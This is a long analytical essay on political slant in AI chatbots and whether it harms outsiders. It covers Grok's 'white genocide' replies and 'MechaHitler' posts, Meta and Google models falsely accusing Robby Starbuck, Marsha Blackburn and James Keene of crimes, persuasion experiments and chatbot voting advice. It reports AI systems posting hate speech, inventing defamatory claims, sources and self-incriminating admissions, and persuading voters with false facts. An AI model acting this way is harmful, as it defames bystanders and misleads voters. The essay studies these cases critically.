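Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that true political neutrality is neither fully attainable nor always desirable. People disagree about what neutrality is, so a company can't simply aim for it and treat every departure as an error. A model can also acquire biases from its training data, its design and its conversations with users. But Joseph Raz, the philosopher whose view of harm came up earlier, held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Fisher and colleagues borrow this idea and propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, including refusing to answer, setting out a range of reasonable views, being open about a lean, and having many different systems so that no single one dominates.

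These approximations conflict. A chatbot that refuses to answer takes no side, but it leaves the user without an answer, and a refusal was what people objected to in the poem dispute. Presenting a range of reasonable views requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable. Having many systems avoids that decision, and Hall likes the idea because no company would then dictate values to everyone. But Harrison reports that Hall also worries people would choose chatbots that only tell them what they already believe.

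Critics reply that even approximate neutrality takes a side. Schaul cites many scholars' view that middle positions tend to benefit whoever is already stronger, and Hall accepts that neutral answers may favour the status quo. Balance can also misrepresent the evidence. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini left the judgement to the individual. Hall uses this example to argue that a chatbot should weigh both sides on questions of value but state the answer plainly when the evidence is overwhelming.

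The experiment by Westwood and his colleagues avoided this problem by comparing answers only with one another. Its results support Fisher's modest claim that a company can get closer to neutrality in ways that both parties notice. But they don't show how far the company should go, or which questions it should answer by presenting two sides.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about that last choice. When the Post asked whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. One reader will think it was doing its job, and another will think that no decent answer treats conquest as an open question. Tariffs are an even harder case. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* points out that most Republicans cited the evidence against tariffs until Trump changed the party's position. A chatbot that gave the same economic answer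 throughout would have come to look left-wing. A Republican who now wants equal space for the case for tariffs and an economist who thinks the evidence is settled cannot both have the default they want.

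## Complaints that name an injured outsider: Grok's antisemitic posts and false claims about real people

Disputes over political neutrality mostly concern the answers users get, but several complaints in 2025 concerned people who had not asked a chatbot for anything. Grok insulted Jews in public posts, and models from Meta and Google falsely accused an activist and a senator of crimes. These cases set a standard for judging weaker claims because the injured outsider is easier to identify than in a dispute about balance.

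### Grok's replies about South Africa in May 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, has an account on his social network X that replies whenever somebody tags it, as Wiggers (2025) explains in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*. On 14 May 2025, it answered dozens of posts with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever the posts were about. One of these posts came from a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. The episode lasted a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

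xAI said that someone had changed the account's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the change had bypassed the company's code review and that xAI reversed it. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten its checks and monitor the account around the clock. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) points out.

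The podcast's complaint is about a defect, because nobody, whatever their politics, wants that answer to a question about baseball. The defect came from inside xAI, not from other users. People reading the thread were bystanders, since they saw the remark without asking for anything. But the remark was so out of place that it looked like a malfunction, and the fact that it was posted doesn't show that anybody believed it or lost anything.

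### The antisemitic posts in July 2025

On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made sweeping claims about people with Jewish surnames. A few days earlier, xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. The company removed this instruction on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

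In an apology that Saturday, xAI blamed a different change. It said a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had unexpectedly brought back old instructions, which altered how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI said this made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, according to The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. Musk had earlier said Grok was "too compliant to user prompts".

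Who is responsible depends on which of these explanations is right. A user who coaxed Grok into praising Hitler got what he asked for, so he can't complain of a defect, but he and xAI both contributed to any harm the post did to others. If a user asked an ordinary question and got an antisemitic reply, the answer was defective, and the harm to others came from xAI's instructions and the extremist posts that Grok had picked up.

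A Turkish court restricted access to Grok after the chatbot generated insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Poland's digital affairs minister said he would report Grok to the European Commission over abusive remarks about Polish politicians, including the prime minister, Donald Tusk. These complaints name the outsiders, but official anger is not evidence that they suffered a loss. The same was true of the Indian government's objection to Gemini's answer about Modi.

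### Public and private answers

If Grok insults Jews in a private chat, only the user sees it unless they share it. On X, other people reading the conversation see it too. xAI's first measures dealt mainly with these public answers. It deleted posts and said it would block hate speech "before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). It also froze Grok's X account, though users could still talk to the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

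Personal settings would not protect a Jewish reader from the public posts. Even if she set her own Grok to be courteous or muted its account, her colleagues would still see what it wrote about people with her surname. Settings might even make matters worse, because someone who chose an abusive Grok could tag it in other people's conversations.

Public posts also leave evidence, since anyone can see what the chatbot wrote and when. A private answer may harm its victim just as badly, and the victim may never find out who read it.

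### Is an insult to a group a spillover?

A sceptic might say that the July posts do not harm a Jewish woman who never hears about them. On this view, if a friend told her about them and she became angry, her anger would express a preference about the answers other people get, like the anger of white people who had never used Gemini. One reply concerns intimidation and the other concerns reputation.

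The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes the argument from intimidation in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). He distinguishes offence, which is a matter of feelings, from the loss of assurance. Members of a minority need assurance that they can work, shop and send their children to school without wondering whether others accept them. Public hate speech weakens that assurance and lets people who share the hatred know that they are not alone. A woman who stops going to synagogue out of fear has lost more than her peace of mind, so her case falls under the exception for fear of a real danger.

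Waldron's argument fits Grok less well than it fits a leaflet. A leaflet shows that somebody nearby holds the view and took the trouble to print it. Grok's posts didn't express a neighbour's settled opinion, and xAI soon removed many of them. But the users who coaxed Grok into such posts were real people, and someone the posts targeted might reasonably worry about them. To establish the harm, we would need to know whether people changed how they lived or received more threats, which we can't infer from widespread outrage.

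The argument from reputation applies even if the victim never learns what Grok wrote. A landlord who believes Grok's claims about Jewish surnames might reject an applicant with such a surname without telling her why. The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952) to uphold a state law against libelling racial and religious groups. It said that a man's job and the respect he receives may depend as much on his group's reputation as on his own merits. American courts have since become much more protective of speech, and they seldom let a member of a large group sue over a statement about the whole group, partly because it is hard to show that the statement harmed any particular member.

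The sceptic is therefore right about the bare insult, but not about fear of a real danger or about lost opportunities. We know that the insults in the July posts reached people who had not asked for them, but we know much less about what those people lost.

### False accusations against Robby Starbuck and Marsha Blackburn

Robby Starbuck is a conservative activist who campaigns against companies' diversity policies. In August 2024, he was pressuring Harley-Davidson when one of its dealers posted a screenshot of output from Meta's chatbot that placed him at the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Starbuck says he was in Tennessee that day. He sued in April 2025, and his complaint, *Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), alleges that the chatbot also produced text saying he had been arrested and charged. He asked for more than $5 million, according to Fortune.

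The Daily Signal reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologised and admitted that the company's fix had not solved the underlying problem. Starbuck and Meta settled that August. As part of the settlement, they agreed to work together on political bias in Meta's chatbot, according to KION. If the settlement compensated Starbuck fully, his loss no longer counts as an externality.

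In October 2025, Starbuck sued Google. His complaint, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), lists 22 statements that Google's models made about him over about two months. They included claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had shot a man in a dispute over a parking space. The models cited news articles that do not exist. Google does not contend that the statements are true. It told the court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce them and had not named "a single person who was actually misled", according to *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025).

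The judge refused to dismiss the suit on 24 July 2026. Adams (2026) explained in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* that at this stage she had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true and ask only whether he could conceivably win. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) notes that Delaware's standard is lower than the federal one. The suit can now go to discovery, where each side has to hand over evidence, but the court has not decided whether Google defamed him.

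Blackburn (2025), a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained to Google's chief executive about Gemma, a model that developers can download. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma produced an account of a state trooper alleging non-consensual acts during her 1987 state senate campaign. She ran in 1998, and there was no such accusation. According to Outlook Business, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but kept it available to developers, saying it had not intended people to ask the model factual questions on the site.

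Senator Marsha Blackburn replied that developers had already built the same model into hundreds of applications, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). She raised the matter in letters and at a Senate hearing rather than in a lawsuit, so it did not lead to a ruling like the one in Starbuck's case.

In all three complaints, a user who wanted the truth got a defective answer. Starbuck and Blackburn could not have prevented this by changing their own settings, because the answers went to other people. The complaints differ on the remaining questions:

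| Question | Starbuck and Meta | Starbuck and Google | Blackburn and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss? | Starbuck, as a bystander | Starbuck, as a bystander if other people received the answers | Blackburn, as a bystander if other people received the answer |
| Whose act caused it? | Meta supplied the false answer and the dealer posted it | Google supplied the answers, but claims that Starbuck provoked them | Google supplied the model, and developers may have passed it on |
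| Is it more than displeasure? | Yes, if the dealer's readers believed the accusation | Yes, if it cost him support or put him in danger | Yes, if voters believed the accusation |

The Google suit depends heavily on who else saw the false answers, because if only Starbuck had received them, he would be a user with a faulty product. His complaint describes a mothers' group that was considering whether to support his business causes. A member looked him up with Google's AI and found the assault allegations, and a woman from the group then asked him whether they were true. The complaint also describes a stranger who told Starbuck he had read on Google AI that Starbuck took part in the riot, and that he believed it. The complaint names neither person, and Starbuck's lawyer admitted that this could become a problem.

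The law also requires less than the economic definition, under which an externality must involve a loss. Adams noted that Delaware doesn't require a reader to have believed the statement or, for some kinds of accusation, proof of a specific financial loss. A false accusation that nobody believes may do its target very little harm, unless it puts him in danger or makes him reasonably afraid. Starbuck says he fears an attack, and the FBI is investigating death threats against him. But he acknowledges in his complaint that he faces such threats anyway because of his activism, so he would need evidence that Google's answers increased the danger.

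Google also relies on its warnings that the answers may be wrong. Adams left this argument for later because she had no evidence of which warnings users had seen. A prominent warning might stop a reader from believing an accusation, but it is not evidence that the person accused accepted the risk, because he was not the one using the product.

### False statements and political slant

Starbuck and Blackburn also allege political bias, which is a separate claim from false accusation. False accusations of crimes can harm people even if the model makes them equally often about members of all parties. A model could also treat conservatives worse without any of its answers reaching someone who acts on them.

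Starbuck's best evidence of slant is his allegation that Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, produced arguments for executing him but refused to do so for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman. This resembles Anthropic's test with paired requests, but Anthropic used 1,350 pairs and Starbuck has one. Bard had already invented a history of hateful rhetoric for him, which may have affected its reply.

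He also relies on what Gemini wrote about itself. It described its false statements as a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people with whom Google's executives disagree, and claimed to have given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams allowed both claims to count at this stage because they were conceivably true, but they are weak evidence. Gemini had no obvious access to its makers' motives, and Starbuck's own complaint reports that Bard falsely claimed Google had apologised to him, so a chatbot can make up admissions as well as accusations. There was better reason to believe Grok when it told a user in May that its creators had instructed it to discuss "white genocide", because a model has access to its system prompt and xAI confirmed that the instruction existed.

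Blackburn alleged a consistent pattern of bias against conservatives, but in her letter she didn't compare how often Gemma produces false criminal accusations against members of each party. She also noted that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not repeat the accusation against her. This supports her argument that Google could have prevented it, but it is also evidence against the idea that Google wanted to smear her.

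Models also generate false criminal accusations against people with no obvious political role. World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗* reports the case of James Keene, an author and television producer. He alleges that Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for killing three women. He had served 17 months for a marijuana offence. In September 2026, a federal court in Illinois accepted two of Google's arguments for dismissing his suit, rejected two others and allowed him to file an amended complaint. To show political slant, researchers would have to ask the same questions about many equally prominent conservatives and progressives and count the false claims about each group.

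### What makes the claim strong

The Harley-Davidson dealer's screenshot is the clearest example of a claimed externality. The accusation was about Starbuck, who had not asked the question, so we can check whether it caused him a loss. The dealer posted the screenshot publicly, so the accusation reached people other than the person who generated it. Changing other users' settings would not have repaired Starbuck's reputation among people who had already believed the screenshot.

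A public channel matters less than the other two features, because a private answer to one employer can lead to someone losing a job. But if the answer is private, the victim has to find the employer who received it. Blackburn's complaint involves no such recipient, while the July posts had a large audience but few victims whose losses we could trace. The claim that a chatbot's slant harms the whole electorate is harder to support than either complaint, because it requires showing both that the answers changed what people did and that this injured somebody else.

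## Testing for spillovers: do slanted answers affect people who did not ask?

A critic who claims that a chatbot's slant harms the whole electorate has to connect several events. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot about rent control before a city referendum. It gives her only the arguments in favour, she changes her mind, and she votes yes. If the law passes, it binds landlords and other tenants who never asked the chatbot anything. She could also spread her new opinion in conversation, or in a letter to the local paper that the chatbot helped her write. If she doesn't change her mind, or changes it and does nothing, the slant affects nobody else.

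Measures of slant cover only the first step, the chatbot's answer. Persuasion experiments cover the second, whether the answer changes the reader's views, but in many of them the researchers told the model to take a side. Those experiments show what a campaign could do with a chatbot. The controversies over political defaults concern models without instructions to persuade, and the evidence on how those models affect readers' views is much weaker.

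### Models told to take a side

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made it liberal for some people, conservative for others and neutral for the rest. In one task, participants asked it about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. On topics that conservatives usually support, Republicans who used the liberal version became less favourable than Republicans who used the neutral one, and Democrats who used the conservative version became more favourable.

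In the other task, participants played a mayor who divides money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

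Fisher and her colleagues chose obscure topics because few people have firm views on them, so those results apply more to an unfamiliar ballot question than to abortion. In the budget task, 48% of participants asked the chatbot for its opinion, which people may do less often when they aren't working on a budget with it. Bias can also influence people without being openly partisan. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people decide whether to change US defence spending. Those whose chatbot framed the decision around particular values changed their budgets significantly compared with those with a neutral one.

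Kobi Hackenburg led two much larger projects on what makes a model persuasive. The first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested chatbots on nearly 77,000 British voters and more than 700 political topics, according to The Spokesman-Review. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that telling chatbots to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8.3 percentage points. Telling them to present a lot of facts and evidence moved opinions by almost 11 points, but it also made the chatbots less reliable, with GPT-4o's accuracy falling from roughly 80% to 60%.

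The second project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Compared with a non-political chat, the debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI models moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

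The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. When more of a partner's claims were false, people were barely more likely to feel that the partner had made things up. A voter persuaded this way could repeat a false claim to friends, believing it to be true.

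Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants in the policy experiments about the same issues again, and 2,782 replied. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. A model raised more than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

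Models told to favour a candidate can also move people who prefer the other one. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans in which talking for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. About a third of the shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

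These experiments show that a determined operator can use a model to change minds. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for text conversations with voters. Unlike a user who asks a question, a voter who receives such messages has had the subject and the side chosen by someone else. To assess the disputes over Gemini or ChatGPT, we need to know how a model affects people's views when nobody has deliberately chosen a side.

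### Ordinary conversations

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) studied 935 registered US voters while Joe Biden was still running against Donald Trump. They assigned 695 of them to discuss the two men's policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 for five exchanges. The other 240 wrote down their own thoughts. The researchers did not tell the models to favour anyone, but all three gave answers that favoured Biden in these conversations. Before and after the task, each participant divided 100 points between the candidates.

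The average number of points participants gave Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4, while his lead among them grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. The change in his lead looks larger because the researchers counted everyone above 50 points as a Biden voter, so an undecided person who moved from 50 to 51 became a new vote for him. The comparison with the control group is the better measure, and it gives an effect of 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model.

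It is also unclear how much of the effect came from slant. Among undecided voters, Llama 3, the model that favoured Biden most, had the largest effect and raised their average from 50 to 57. Among Trump supporters, Llama 3 had the smallest effect, and GPT-4, which favoured Biden least, moved them four times as far. Some Trump supporters who noticed the lean became more committed to Trump. One who became less committed praised the AI because it "wasn't biased". Potter and colleagues say they cannot tell which feature of the conversations changed people's minds.

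A later experiment, reported in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), directly compared a model's default behaviour with its behaviour under instructions to persuade. Voters discussed a policy issue with a model, which in some conversations had been told to argue for one side. Without that instruction, the researchers detected no effect on voters' positions, and they could rule out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance would matter. With it, people moved more than 10 percentage points further than in the other conversations. Voters moved 3.5 points towards the model's position on average, but because that figure combines both groups, it doesn't describe everyday use.

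The two results may be compatible, because Potter and colleagues asked about two candidates while Aldahoul and colleagues asked about issues. Aldahoul and colleagues also compared the positions of 43 models with those of legislators, judges and voters, and found that the same model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one issue and to the right of committed Republicans on another. Someone who talks to such a model about several issues may therefore be pushed in both directions. The experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues is still more relevant to a complaint about defaults, because it tested the same models with and without an instruction to take a side.

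Other evidence suggests that ordinary answers do have some effect. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that the summaries chatbots write in response to simple history questions can influence readers' social and political opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) adds that even factually accurate summaries can do this, and describes the shifts as subtle.

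A change of opinion is not necessarily a harm, either. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to judge such changes without first agreeing on the right answer. It uses deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts from opposing sides and discusses the subject before answering again. If a chatbot moves people's opinions in the same direction as this deliberation does, its influence is harder to call manipulation.

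In the study, 4,088 Americans talked to one of six models, three-quarters of them about a policy topic and the rest about travel. Of those who discussed US politics, 44% said the conversation had changed their views. Across 65 proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in earlier deliberative polls, while the conversations about travel produced no such pattern. Deliberation had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but talking to the chatbots did not.

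So we can't assume that the tenant's neighbours lost anything just because a chatbot changed her mind. It may have given her a good argument for rent control that she had overlooked, as a public meeting might have done. The neighbours have a better case if she would have changed her mind back after hearing the other side.

### From one person's writing to other readers

People also pass on a chatbot's slant when they publish text that it helped to write. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant set to favour one side. The assistant changed the opinions expressed in their posts, according to 500 independent judges, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions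 Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar change of attitude.

One explanation is that people writing with an assistant start with its suggestions instead of their own ideas. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes people who stop searching their memories for ideas and instead evaluate and develop what the assistant suggests. Ideas it never suggests may not occur to them.

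In the experiment on social media, the researchers chose the assistant's opinion, so it resembles the experiments on models told to persuade. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal et al., 2024) tested something closer to a default. In that study, 118 people from India and the United States wrote with and without AI suggestions, and the suggestions moved the Indian writers towards Western styles. An Indian writer who dislikes this has a complaint as a user, because he and an American writer get the same assistant. His readers are outsiders who may lose some of the variety in what they read, although one altered essay, like one stereotyped image, makes little difference to them.

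Slanted answers can also harm people who never used the assistant without changing anyone's view of the issue itself. Suppose a city councillor reads 200 letters about a proposed bus lane. Half of the writers used an assistant that tends to suggest arguments in favour, and some of them sound more enthusiastic than they are as a result. The councillor concludes that residents want the lane and votes for it. Residents who wrote nothing then live with a decision based on a mistaken view of local opinion.

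This example is invented, but *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) investigates the misunderstanding that the example depends on. The researchers studied how readers perceive the writers and their opinions, rather than comparing texts. As the title indicates, AI assistance distorted those perceptions. This is the most direct evidence that an assistant can affect someone other than its user, because the readers had not asked it for anything. To establish an externality, we would still need to show that a reader, or somebody who relies on the reader's judgement, was worse off as a result.

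### Chatbots as voting aids

Dutch voters often use online tools that compare their answers to policy questions with the parties' positions. Before the general election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested whether chatbots could do the same job. Its *AP warns* (2025) compares four well-known chatbots with two of these tools, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%.

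The two parties were the far-right PVV, with about 30% of the recommendations, and the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, with about 25%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports the authority's explanation that the chatbots sent almost any right-wing preference to the PVV and any left-wing preference to GroenLinks-PvdA. So the chatbots didn't favour one side, and a moderate conservative could lose his best match as easily as a moderate progressive could. University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that some parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA), were practically invisible in the recommendations even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

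Researchers at the University of Copenhagen found a similar distortion in 2026 when they asked chatbots to recommend parties to fictional voters, created from real candidates' answers to a voting test. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right disproportionately often. Some models never gave the Conservatives or Venstre, another large centre-right party, as a first choice.

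If a voter asks which party best matches his views and is told the PVV when the best match is the CDA, the answer is wrong, and supporters of both parties could agree on that. If he then votes for the PVV, parliament represents his views a little less accurately, and perhaps also the views of other people who live under it. This case is stronger than most claims about political slant because we can check the recommendation against the parties' positions without deciding which party deserves to win.

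But the authority tested only which parties the chatbots recommended, and didn't measure whether this changed anyone's vote. Some users would notice that they disagree with the party a chatbot suggests. D66 came first in the election although the chatbots had rarely recommended it, while the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA both lost seats. This doesn't rule out an effect, since the two parties might have lost even more without the chatbots, but other influences on voters were clearly larger.

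### How far could an election move?

A rough estimate helps to show what size of effect is plausible. Assume that 30% of voters consult a chatbot before an election, that 20% of those ask about the disputed matter, and that the answers make 3 in every 100 of these people switch to the same side. All three figures are assumptions. Multiplying them gives

0.30 × 0.20 × 3 points = 0.18 points.

Among a million voters, 300,000 would consult a chatbot, 60,000 would ask about the disputed matter, and 1,800 would switch. Each switch moves a vote from one candidate to the other, so the gap between them would change by 3,600 votes, or 0.36 percentage points. This would not change the result of most elections. But Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about 12,000 votes out of 5 million, and under the same assumptions the gap there would have changed by 18,000.

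We can replace some of these assumptions with figures from research. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, estimated that one in ten Dutch citizens was likely to ask AI for election advice. That 10% replaces the assumed 6% who ask about the disputed matter. The size of the shift then depends mainly on whether somebody told the model to persuade:

| Share of voters who ask | Shift among those who ask | Change in the total |
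|---|---|---|
| 6% (assumed) | 3 points (assumed) | 0.18 points |
| 10% | 1.5 to 2.3 points, ordinary models (Potter and colleagues) | 0.15 to 0.23 points |
| 10% | None detected, ordinary models (Aldahoul and colleagues) | None detected |
| 10% | 12.9 points, models told to persuade, straight afterwards (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 1.29 points |
| 10% | 1.9 points, the same people months later (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 0.19 points |

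The table combines data on Dutch habits with American and British experiments, so it gives only orders of magnitude. It also treats a change on an opinion scale as a change in votes, which can overstate or understate the effect. A committed Trump supporter who gives Biden 11 points instead of 8 still votes for Trump, while a tiny shift can decide an undecided voter's choice.

Timing matters more than the table suggests. If a third of the effect remains after several weeks, the assumed 0.18 points shrinks to 0.06 for people who asked that long before the election. If only a seventh remains, as in the longer follow-up, the effect is about 0.03 points. The effect of a conversation the night before the vote would fade much less. Regular users might also renew the effect each time they ask, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the topics that still need research.

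The experiments also paid people to talk about politics, and a typical conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments lasted 14 minutes. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes research led by Zhongren Chen of Yale, whose first experiment had 5,150 participants and dealt with immigration. Chen and his colleagues concluded that political chatbots' effect on real elections is substantially limited because it is hard to get many people to engage with them. This limit applies most to chatbots that campaigns set up, because people who already use ChatGPT for other things don't need to be persuaded to open it.

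However, the estimate leaves out everyone the user influences. If one in ten of the 1,800 people who switched persuaded a friend to do the same, another 180 votes would change. None of the experiments on belief described above measured whether users persuaded others, although conversation is one of the main ways an opinion could spread to people who never asked the chatbot.

### Many voters and few models

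The estimate assumes all the shifts go in the same direction. Voters have always received bad advice, but advice from thousands of unconnected people partly cancels out. If each of the 60,000 voters had asked a different adviser, each with the same 3-point influence but equally likely to lean either way, the typical net effect would be about 0.03 × √60,000, or roughly 7 votes instead of 1,800.

If the 60,000 were divided equally among six chatbots, each with its own independent lean, each chatbot would move 300 votes one way or the other. The typical net effect would be about 300 × √6, or roughly 700 votes. Several companies would reduce the net effect much less than thousands of separate advisers would, and only if their products lean in different directions.

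The available evidence suggests that people who switch between competing chatbots may often receive the same political influence. When Potter and colleagues had 18 models vote in 100 rounds of a simulated contest between Biden and Trump, 16 chose Biden every time, and the other two chose him in most rounds. Hewitt and colleagues tested six models from six competing companies and found no significant overall difference in how the models changed people's opinions.

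Chatbots that influence people in similar ways may all be right, just as six competent doctors may give the same advice because it is correct. Hewitt and colleagues' comparison with deliberative polls leaves room for that explanation. But a widely used model can also make the same mistake for everybody at once. A local newspaper that misdescribes a party misleads one town, while a chatbot could repeat the error in every constituency on the same day. An estimate for a single election does not capture this, because the same small shift could decide several close contests.

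### Newspapers persuade too

Hardly anyone says that a person who subscribes to a conservative newspaper imposes an externality on his progressive neighbours, even though newspapers have always taken sides and their readers vote on laws that bind everyone. Partisan news can also shift votes. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), compared American towns where cable companies had introduced Fox News by 2000 with towns where they had not. They estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, at least twice the 0.18 points assumed for chatbots.

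One reply is that economists could consistently count both. Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that voters have little reason to inform themselves, because a single vote almost never decides an election. Suppose a badly designed rent law would cost each of a city's 100,000 residents $50. A voter who supports it after careless reading helps to cause a loss of $5 million but bears only $50 of it herself. The other residents did not agree to her carelessness and were not compensated for it. On this view the spillover comes from voting on poor information, whether she got it from a chatbot, a newspaper or a relative.

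That reply works best when the information is false. If the tenant read only true arguments for rent control, a landlord who loses the referendum has mostly lost a political argument. Counting his loss as an externality would mean counting the effects of every successful editorial and election speech too. The objection therefore defeats the claim that a lean is a spillover merely because it persuades people. It is weaker when the chatbot invents facts or recommends a party whose positions don't match the voter's.

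Chatbots might still deserve separate treatment if readers can protect themselves from a newspaper's slant but not from a chatbot's. A newspaper's politics are usually well known, whereas a chatbot's default is harder to see. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, people who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as people who didn't. But the researchers could not randomly assign who noticed it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that models persuade people less when people see them as biased, and that most people in its control group did not yet have strong opinions about the models' politics. If so, public complaints about slant could weaken its effect on voters, whether or not the complaints are accurate.

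Competition also protects newspaper readers by showing them when a matter is in dispute. Someone who distrusts one paper's account can buy a rival with different politics and see that the two disagree. But a voter who checks one chatbot against another could get the same lean from both and take their agreement as confirmation.

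## Sorting the claims in the 2025 "woke AI" order and in the case against it

Switching chatbots does little for someone who dislikes a lean that most of them share, but a very large customer can press the companies to change it. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump told US federal agencies to use their buying power in this way. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, lets them buy only large language models (LLMs) that comply with two requirements, the Unbiased AI Principles. The order binds agencies, so a company that doesn't want to sell to the government can ignore it.

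### What the order complains about

Trump begins by predicting that AI will play a critical role in how Americans of all ages learn new skills, get information and live their daily lives. He then warns that ideological biases or social agendas in a model can distort the quality and accuracy of its output.

The warning about accuracy is a complaint about a defect. The sentence about how Americans learn suggests a wider harm: if a generation learns history from slanted models, people who never use a chatbot will also be affected. But the order doesn't identify any non-users who have been harmed this way or explain how a slanted answer would affect them.

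Most of the blame falls on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The order groups four things under that name, and they lead to different kinds of complaint:

| What counts as DEI under the order | Invented example | Type of complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex | A user asks for crime figures by sex and gets false ones | Defect |
| Manipulating racial or sexual representation | A user asks for "a judge" and gets a woman | Disagreement over a default, or a defect if he specified a man |
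| Incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism | A user asks why two groups have different average incomes, and the answer lists discrimination among the causes | Disagreement over a default, or a defect if the answer misreports the evidence |
| Discriminating by race or sex | An employer's model ranks applicants lower because of their race | Externality, if it costs an applicant the job |

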